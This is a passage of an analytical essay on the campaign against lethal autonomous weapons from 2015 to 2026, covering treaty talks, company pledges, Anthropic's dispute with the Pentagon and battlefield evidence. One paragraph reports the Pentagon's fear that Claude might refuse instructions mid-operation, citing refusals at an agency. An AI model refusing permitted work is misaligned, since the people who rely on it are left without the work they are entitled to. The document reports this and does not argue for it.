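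Belfield attributes much of this influence to the scarcity of AI specialists. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and employers found them hard to replace. He treats employees, managers and the US government as three parties who must all agree before America's leading AI organisations do research on autonomous weapons. This somewhat overstates the employees' power, because the government can turn to other organisations. Belfield himself points out that Google depends on the public's goodwill more than Palantir does, since Palantir sells mainly to large clients. He also expected the supply of specialists to grow, which would make each of them easier to replace.

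It is harder to credit the campaign with the new allies. Roff and Scharre both contributed to the 2018 report, but they had worked on autonomous weapons before the July letter, and research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge organised the workshop.

There is little evidence that the campaign made defence officials mistrust the safety community. Belfield writes that activism had temporarily paused, "and perhaps lastingly complicated", relations between the US military and American technology firms. He was referring mostly to Google, whose employees had protested against Project Maven, a protest FLI did not organise. Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers about their trust in the military, but did not measure the military's trust in them. Interviews with officials would be better evidence, but Scharre's part in the 2018 report shows that at least one former Pentagon policymaker was happy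 to work with the safety community.

### The dispute among effective altruists

In 2020 Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, wrote that parts of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, seemed to doubt that autonomous weapons were important. He addressed his reply, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety*, to people who worry mainly about catastrophes. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) Aguirre argued that lethal autonomous weapons could become weapons of mass destruction. He also saw them as a test of whether the world could avoid an arms race, give machines acceptable values and govern them.

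If autonomous weapons are a test of whether states can agree on rules for AI, people who care only about advanced AI have a reason to work on present weapons. States that cannot agree on rules for these weapons may well fail to agree on rules for advanced AI, which is harder to imagine. But the test is imperfect, because inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than a setting in a drone's software. A treaty on advanced AI might therefore succeed even if one on drones had failed.

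Kyle Bogosian, who also posted as kbog, argued the opposite on the Effective Altruism Forum. In an early post, Bogosian, who counts himself among ordinary soldiers, objected to the argument that robots will make war more frequent because leaders will no longer fear losing troops. He thought this argument meant letting soldiers die to restrain politicians, and said it would equally justify banning body armour and medics. His objection is a good reply to anyone who thinks protecting soldiers is always bad. However, body armour saves some soldiers, while an army of machines could reduce one side's losses almost to zero, so it might affect politicians much more.

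kbog (2019), in *On AI weapons*, concluded that there was no compelling reason to oppose the weapons at that time, and that they might do more good than harm. He thought critics dwelt too much on accidents and moral dilemmas, and not enough on who would control the weapons in a struggle for power within a country. The July letter had also warned of dictators, so Bogosian shared one of the signatories' main fears without sharing their conclusion.

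A reply under Aguirre's essay, apparently also by Bogosian, reversed the idea of a test. He argued that advanced AI will almost certainly make decisions about killing one day, so people need to work out how it should make them. In his view, a moral dilemma in designing a weapon is no reason to abandon it, and critics have to show that armed forces will resolve such dilemmas badly. Another reader complained that FLI assumed some law would help, when regulation often does damage. The complaint was fair, given how early FLI had called for a ban.

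Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving money away, accepted that the subject was important but did not accept that donors should fund work toward a ban. Its report, *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications*, advises donors to concentrate on strategic risks, such as the effect on nuclear stability, and on the states most likely to build the weapons. Talks between two countries could be a start, which makes sense because no leading developer of AI supported a ban in 2017. But an agreement between two great powers would not stop other countries from making cheap drones.

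### Choosing a different strategy

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer wanted a binding treaty but thought the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was pursuing it in the wrong way. Sauer belongs to ICRAC, one of the campaign's founders. Rosert and Sauer compared the campaign with the successful efforts against blinding lasers and landmines, and found that it had copied them too closely.

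| | The campaign's strategy | Rosert and Sauer's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | Machines cannot tell civilians from soldiers | Letting machines kill people violates human dignity |
| Rule | A ban on the weapons | A duty to keep human control |
| Forum | The CCW, and perhaps a separate treaty later | The CCW, with majority votes |

Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the campaign's argument implies the weapons become acceptable once they can distinguish civilians from soldiers. The July letter mostly avoids this problem because its case rests on the danger of an arms race and on what murderous owners would do with the weapons.

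The appeal to dignity does not depend on how good the software is, but it may persuade fewer people. Rosert and Sauer themselves say that a campaign's message should be simple, concrete and emotional. Opponents of blinding lasers could ask people to imagine losing their sight, but it is harder to imagine the added wrong of being killed by a program's choice rather than a soldier's.

A duty to keep human control, like requirement κ in the warlord example, would apply to any weapon. States would have to agree on how much control is enough, but not on which weapons count as autonomous. In *Stepping back from the brink*, Sauer calls a binding obligation of this kind difficult to achieve but feasible.

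Majority voting looks less promising, because the states that benefit from the veto would presumably fight to keep it and could refuse to join a protocol adopted over their objections. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* favours leaving the CCW instead. Campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions each left after one failed attempt there, while the campaign against autonomous weapons stayed for two review cycles, over ten years.

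Campaigners have since been reconsidering their methods more generally. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026), a guide from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic for disarmament campaigns of all kinds, recommends that campaigners adapt their messages, partnerships and tactics to harder times but keep their principles.

Some AI researchers doubt that any such campaign could win a ban. In slides for a machine-learning conference in 2024, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argued that armies already have too many autonomous weapons, and find them too useful, for a ban to succeed. They said that banned weapons tend to be both inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently either. They would instead limit how armies use autonomous weapons and how much autonomy the weapons have, so that they add to human-operated weapons without replacing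 them. Landmines are a partial counterexample, since armies found them useful and most states still gave them up, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning them.

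## 2018–2026: treaty talks, company limits and the letter's forecasts

The United States and Russia, which stayed out of the landmine treaty, also did a lot to hold back the talks on autonomous weapons. In November 2018 the CCW's members agreed to keep talking for another year, with less meeting time and no clear objective, as Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018) complained. (The campaign has since dropped "Campaign to" from its name.)

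A year later the members endorsed eleven guiding principles. They agreed, among other things, that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should assess the risks when designing and testing them. They also agreed to consider the risk that terrorists might get hold of the weapons. The principles, which governments wrote, therefore cover accidents and one kind of misuse, but they don't mention use by dictators, which the July 2015 letter had warned about.

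None of the eleven principles prohibits anything. At the Sixth Review Conference, in December 2021, the members again agreed only to continue the talks. The American representative called this "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled out no outcome, while ICRAC's Noel Sharkey called it "a complete failure", according to Fortune (2021). The two descriptions are compatible, since a mandate that commits nobody can suit a state that wants to keep its options open.

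In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the president of the Red Cross jointly called for a legal instrument by 2026. The next month, the CCW's members asked the Group of Governmental Experts to work out "elements of an instrument" by the Seventh Review Conference in 2026. The Group was to meet ten days a year and decide by consensus. Among diplomats an "instrument" can be a treaty or a mere declaration, and Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* pointed out that the members had not agreed that this one should be legal.

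### The votes in New York

Supporters of a treaty also took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on draft resolutions in the autumn before they go to a vote in the full Assembly.

| Year | First Committee (for, against, abstaining) | Full Assembly (for, against, abstaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164, 5, 8 | 152, 4, 11 |
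| 2024 | 161, 3, 13 | 166, 3, 15 |
| 2025 | 156, 5, 8 | 164, 6, 7 |

The committee's counts come from the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. For the Assembly, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* gives the 2023 count of 152 votes, Human Rights Watch (2024) gives the 2024 result, and the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) gives the latest result. Small changes in the counts mean little, because they partly depend on how many delegations were in the room.

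The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, and the 2024 resolution set up talks in New York open to every state, including those outside the CCW. A government could vote for both and still oppose a ban or any other treaty.

In October 2026 the First Committee went further and called for negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea against, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The total had hardly changed in three years, but the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry, had switched from voting in favour to voting against. Israel and North Korea had previously abstained, and India, which had previously voted against, no longer did.

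### The elements of September 2026

The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its Dutch chair told diplomats, according to a UN transcript. The report contains the elements its members had requested three years earlier. It describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that complying with international law requires human judgement and control, and includes restrictions on systems that cannot comply.

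Getting even this far was difficult. In March the chair had told ThePrint that states would realistically miss the 2026 deadline for a binding agreement, which was outside his remit anyway. The draft at that time used the phrase "context appropriate human judgment and control", which combines the American preference, "judgment", with the campaigners' preference, "control", and makes how much of either is enough depend on the context.

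Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on cuts before they accepted the text, and Human Rights Watch (2026) listed them. The final version leaves out:

- design and development;
- all international law other than humanitarian law;
- ethical considerations;
- predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

The second cut may matter most for the dangers the July letter warned of. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict. When a government sends armed quadcopters against protesters in peacetime, the law that forbids this is mainly human rights law. A treaty limited to humanitarian law would therefore not cover a dictator who uses such weapons to control his own population, unless his opponents were organised enough to fight a war.

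A treaty that did not cover design and development would regulate how armies use the weapons but might not stop a factory from producing them by the million. Russell thought inspectors had the best chance of success at the production stage. The last cut removes most of what the campaigners had won on accidents, along with the traceability that Gubrud and Altmann's sealed records were meant to provide.

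Human Rights Watch still considered the text a sufficient foundation for negotiations. The ICRC had said much the same about a draft in August, though it listed additions it wanted. Both organisations needed the elements to look ready, since an incomplete text would have given opponents a reason to delay. But their judgement is reasonable, because negotiators could restore the missing provisions, though the main difficulty would be that the states that had removed them would also be negotiating.

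### The Seventh Review Conference

The CCW's 128 members met in Geneva from Monday 16 November 2026 until the early hours of Saturday. Khaama Press reported in *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* that seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Campaigners wanted these negotiations to take only one year. In a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked for a new CCW protocol that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest.

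Russia began by refusing to approve the agenda. It also asked for tight limits on how much the European Union and other observers could speak, which the other members rejected, according to Al Bayan's *الأمم المتحدة تفشل في التوصل إلى حظر ملزم لـ "الروبوتات القاتلة*. The dispute led the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and the members never reviewed how states were carrying out the existing protocols. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes an earlier case in which an entire annual meeting was held informally because Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if observers had a smaller role.

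Under the consensus rule, a state can block a treaty without arguing against it. Russia says existing humanitarian law is enough. The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules. But the United States issued a voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023 and collected endorsements from about 50 other countries, so it did not object to every common standard, at least then.

The members finally gave the Group of Governmental Experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument on applying humanitarian law to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which may or may not be a binding protocol. "Elaborate" is stronger than "discuss", and negotiators argued for hours overnight about a handful of words. But a state that opposes a treaty can take part for two years and then refuse to make the result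 binding.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that the path to a binding instrument was "still open; it's not closed", according to Anews. She called the agreement a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse", in a report carried by Business Standard (*Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

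In October, 163 states voted in New York for a resolution on negotiating an instrument. In Geneva, about 100 countries backed binding rules within a short time, according to Reuters; Anews cites a Stop Killer Robots figure of more than 95. Part of the difference is that the UN has 193 members and the CCW only 128. The rest is presumably due to states that support negotiations but have not decided whether they want to be bound.

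The lower number had still grown quickly. In early September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 CCW members, already 55% of the membership. That would have been enough to begin negotiations if the CCW made decisions by vote.

### The Red Cross and FLI

By 2026 the Red Cross had a more precise proposal than the July 2015 letter. It wanted states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict and those that target people, and to restrict the others. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) reports that Cordula Droege, the Red Cross's director for international law, said the organization was not asking for a ban on every autonomous weapon.

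The Red Cross's proposal deals better with the cases that had troubled the letter's defenders. The signatories wanted to ban "offensive" weapons, so Walsh had to explain why the Phalanx gun was allowed and could not easily explain why the Korean sentry robot was not. The proposal allows the Phalanx because it shoots at missiles, and forbids the sentry robot in automatic mode because it shoots at people, whether or not it is defending anything. It forbids the armed quadcopter for the same reason, however accurate the quadcopter is.

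FLI kept lobbying for a treaty throughout. In September 2026 it co-sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross, the UN human rights office and others, where ministers called for negotiations to begin in November, according to FLI's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). After the Geneva conference, Max Tegmark, who now chairs FLI, gave up on the CCW. FLI's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026) quotes him calling the outcome "an empty agreement" and the process "shambolic". He implored frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard", apparently meaning the General Assembly.

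He was right that the consensus rule had prevented negotiations that most members wanted. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could begin with a hundred or more countries, and might make the weapons disreputable even in countries that didn't join. But several European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty, the usual model for such a treaty, because they felt threatened by Russia. The more useful a banned weapon is against a neighbour who still has it, the harder it is to keep countries in the treaty, and autonomous weapons may well be more useful than mines.

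### The 2018 pledge and Google's rule

In July 2018, while the treaty talks continued, FLI published a pledge for companies and researchers to sign. Signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. More than 160 organisations and about 2,400 individuals signed at the start, including Google DeepMind, its co-founder Demis Hassabis, and Musk.

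The pledge went further than the 2015 letter, which asked governments to act but did not commit its signatories to anything. A company that signed the pledge also gave up business, at least in principle. But FLI could not check or enforce the promise, and a company could keep it while selling the army nearly everything needed for an autonomous weapon.

Google worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon program started in 2017 that used computer vision to identify vehicles and other objects in drone footage. People still chose the targets, so Maven was not an autonomous weapon. About 3,000 Google employees nevertheless demanded that the company leave the project and stay out of warfare altogether, and in June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract. Other companies, including Palantir, continued the work.

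In the same month, Google published principles for its use of AI. The company ruled out weapons and other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people or directly facilitate injury, but said it would continue to work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. The rule resembled the protocol on blinding lasers, which covers only lasers designed to blind. Neither covers a product that does harm as a side effect of another purpose, so Google could have argued that software for sorting video was allowed.

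Google removed the rule in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it. Hassabis, who by then led all of Google's AI research, explained the new principles in a post with another executive, James Manyika. They pointed to global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Hassabis was now citing competition as a reason to drop a limit, ten years after signing the July letter, which warned that military competition in AI would end badly. The two views are not strictly contradictory, since someone may want a treaty and still refuse to hold back without one, as each state does in the prisoner's dilemma.

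Google's employees had also lost influence. In May 2024 about 200 people at DeepMind, roughly 5% of its staff, asked the company to end its military contracts, but Google did not end them. Haydn Belfield had expected employees to lose bargaining power once AI specialists were less scarce. Many of Google's competitors had also begun taking military work, which may have mattered as much because an employee who left in protest had fewer places to go.

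### What the signatories' companies do now

By 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreements to use AI from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Musk, who founded xAI, had signed the letter of July 2015, the founders' letter of 2017 and the 2018 pledge. Meta had opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024, when Yann LeCun was its chief AI scientist.

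The signatories had compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who wanted nothing to do with chemical and biological weapons. Their companies now supply the armed forces most likely to build autonomous weapons, and outsiders cannot see what those forces do with a model on a classified network. None of this proves that any signatory has broken their word. A language model that summarises intelligence reports is not a lethal autonomous weapon, and LeCun did not run Meta's business.

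### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic came closest of the companies to keeping limits on military use. Dario Amodei, who had helped write the 2016 agenda on accidents, founded it with his sister Daniela and others in 2021, after FLI had written its letters. The company did take military work. By its own account, it was the first AI company to put an advanced model on classified government networks, in June 2024, and a year later it was one of four companies that received Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each. American forces reportedly used its model, Claude, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026.

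Anthropic asked for only two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It said that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also said that today's most advanced models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and that using them this way would endanger American soldiers and civilians.

Anthropic objects to surveillance because of misuse, since a system that watched everyone perfectly would violate their rights even more. Its objection to weapons is about accidents, so if next year's models are reliable enough, Anthropic will have to find another reason or give way. The July letter's signatories objected to autonomous weapons even if they worked as intended.

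There are still good reasons for an AI company to argue from reliability. A general is more likely to listen to a supplier who says a product isn't ready than to one who says the customer can't be trusted with it. Reliability is also a subject that AI companies know about. But the argument doesn't apply when the weapon is reliable and its owner means harm.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked Anthropic to drop both limits, and it refused. On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws, which also allowed the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of other contractors' work. Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

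Anthropic won the first case in August, when a federal judge in California found that the designation was unlawful and that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). It lost the second on 25 September, when a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the second law applies if a supplier's product could be a risk, even if the supplier has no bad intentions.

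The government's evidence for the risk was that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department feared that people would die if the model refused to cooperate mid-operation, and the judges found this fear reasonable. Both sides therefore called the model unreliable, but Anthropic worried that it would attack when it shouldn't, while the Pentagon worried that it would disobey instructions.

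In the warlord example, someone other than the owner added a requirement, κ, that a person must approve each target. Anthropic tried to impose a similar requirement through a contract, but the customer removed Anthropic as a supplier and by May had agreements with eight others. The warlord, too, would presumably have bought a different system. A single company's limit can hold only if its competitors adopt the same one or the law protects it, and the appeals court did not protect Anthropic's.

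On 13 October Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The challenge was still open in mid-November. Anthropic put its losses from the exclusion at billions of dollars (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*), but on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock-market listing so far. It could afford to refuse the Pentagon, though a small drone maker with one customer probably could not.

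### Evidence from the battlefield

The July 2015 letter's signatories made forecasts as well as demands, and after eleven years the forecasts can be checked. Much of the public evidence comes from wars in which software played some part in an attack, but an attack counts as autonomous only if the software also chose the target.

| Case | Who chose the target? | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
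| Libya, 2020: Kargu-2 quadcopters | Possibly the software | Ability reported, autonomous attack unconfirmed |
| Ukraine: drones with "last-mile" guidance | A pilot | Widely reported |
| Ukraine, 2023: Saker Scout quadcopters | The software | Claimed by the manufacturer |
| Kherson, Ukraine, from 2024: small Russian drones | A pilot | Investigated by a UN commission |
| Gaza, from 2023: target lists | Software proposed, officers approved | Reported by journalists, partly disputed by the army |

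In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied with the Libyan government had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, to pursue Khalifa Haftar's retreating troops a year earlier. The panel wrote that these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that any of them had attacked in this mode or killed anyone. The case still became famous as the first time a machine had decided to kill a person. The manufacturer, STM, later said that an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks. Neither this denial nor the company's marketing is strong evidence, because an arms company has reasons to advertise autonomy to customers and deny it to critics.

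In Ukraine, a pilot usually flies the drone by video until the target is in view, then marks it on the screen, and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres. Jamming is worst over this stretch, and a low-flying drone tends to lose its radio link there. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to around 70–80%.

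That is a large improvement, but the pilot still chooses each target, so the drone is more like a guided missile than an autonomous weapon. In the earlier example, ten pilots with remotely controlled drones killed 6 people in an hour. If five times as many attacks succeeded, they would kill 30, still far fewer than the 1,000 that the autonomous fleet killed.

The Ukrainian company Saker claimed to have gone further, telling *New Scientist* in October 2023 that its quadcopters had attacked Russian forces on a small scale without an operator's decision. Its software was meant to recognise 64 kinds of military object, such as tanks, so it targeted equipment more than people. Nobody has independently confirmed the attacks, but the claim is plausible because software that can follow a tank through smoke and jamming is close to software that can pick one out.

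In Gaza, the Israeli army used AI to suggest whom to attack. The magazine *+972* reported in April 2024 that the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before approving an attack. The army disputed this and said that analysts checked every target. If the report is right, ten officers working at that speed could get through the whole list in less than 21 hours. Legally, a person chose every target, but this is close to the case Roff and Moyes described in 2016, in which someone presses a button when the computer prompts them.

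Outsiders have trouble learning more than this, because a drone's wreckage may show what its software could do but rarely which mode it was in. Gubrud and Altmann had proposed sealed records for this reason, but no army keeps them for inspectors.

### Feasible within years

The signatories wrote that deploying autonomous weapons would be practically feasible within years, not decades. This forecast was right for weapons that attack vehicles. If Saker's account is true, deployment took eight years, and the Libyan evidence suggests it may have taken five.

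The forecast is harder to judge for the letter's own example, quadcopters that search a city for people who fit a description, because there is no well-documented case of one. But the signatories were probably right about this too, since they predicted that the weapons would be feasible, not that anyone would use them. The parts exist, and Russell told diplomats in 2015 that software already recognised faces about as well as people did.

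Some recent statements are weaker evidence for the forecast than they seem. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* calls the weapons "already a reality". But its definition of autonomous weapons includes missile defences and the Harpy, so the claim would already have been true when the signatories made their prediction.

### Cheap and widespread

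They also expected the weapons to become cheap and common, like Kalashnikovs. Small armed drones have become both. A simple one costs a few hundred dollars, about as much as a rifle, and Ukraine set a target of making a million in 2024 and exceeded it. In 2017 Scharre doubted that governments would mass-produce small drones as weapons of mass destruction. Governments have since mass-produced them for use against soldiers, which is roughly how Russell and his co-authors had expected large stocks to arise.

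Almost all of Ukraine's millions of drones need a pilot, however, so it would be wrong to count them as autonomous weapons. The hardware in the forecast has arrived, but so far only a minority of drones have added autonomy. That may soon change, because a guidance module is cheap compared with training a pilot, and software is easy to copy.

### An arms race

The signatories thought that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. In August 2026 the UN and the Red Cross said in a joint statement, quoted in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*, that "a race toward greater autonomy in weapons systems is already well underway". Both were asking for a treaty at the time, and "greater autonomy" covers more than autonomous weapons. But there is other evidence of a race. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme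 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, and said it wanted to offset China's advantage in numbers. North Korea boasted of an AI-enabled torpedo system a week before the 2026 conference.

This looks like an arms race, though not entirely for the reason the letter gave. In the example of two rival states, good defences such as jammers and nets removed the incentive to build the weapons. In Ukraine, jammers seem to have had the opposite effect. They cut the radio link between pilot and drone, which an autonomous drone does not need, so each improvement in jamming made autonomy more attractive to both armies. Each side would have had this incentive even if the other had never built an autonomous weapon.

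From 2024 both armies also got around jamming with drones that unrolled a thin optical cable behind them, which kept the pilot in control to the end. These drones have a limited range and the cable can snag or break, but they show that an army under pressure can still leave the decision to attack with a person. Nets also proved useful. Ukrainians hung netting over roads near the front, a larger version of Scharre's chicken wire.

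### Terrorists and dictators

The signatories predicted that it was only a matter of time before autonomous weapons reached terrorists, dictators and warlords. This had begun to come true for remotely piloted drones by 2018, when Brundage and colleagues cited the Islamic State and Hamas as examples. There is no confirmed case involving autonomous weapons. Before the 2026 conference, the UN human rights office warned only that such weapons "could become" increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals.

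Tegmark went further in his statement after the conference: "Slaughterbots are killing innocent civilians and proliferating to bad actors." The public evidence does not support this if he means weapons like the ones in the film, which find and kill people by themselves. The claim is true of small armed drones in general, but most of those are not autonomous, and the treaty FLI wants would not cover them.

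In the best-documented atrocity with small drones, each attack was carried out by a pilot who could see the victims on a screen and choose whether to attack. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had been hunting civilians in and around the city of Kherson since the previous summer. They had killed nearly 150 people, including pedestrians, cyclists and ambulance crews. The commission concluded that these killings were murders amounting to crimes against humanity.

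The attacks therefore met the requirement that a person approve every target. Campaigners had reasonably hoped that some people would refuse to kill civilians. Some in Kherson may have refused, but the army found enough who were willing. Relying on pilots limited the scale of the attacks, since each pilot could follow only one victim at a time. An army with the same intentions and a few thousand autonomous drones would not have that limit, which is what the signatories had warned about in 2015.
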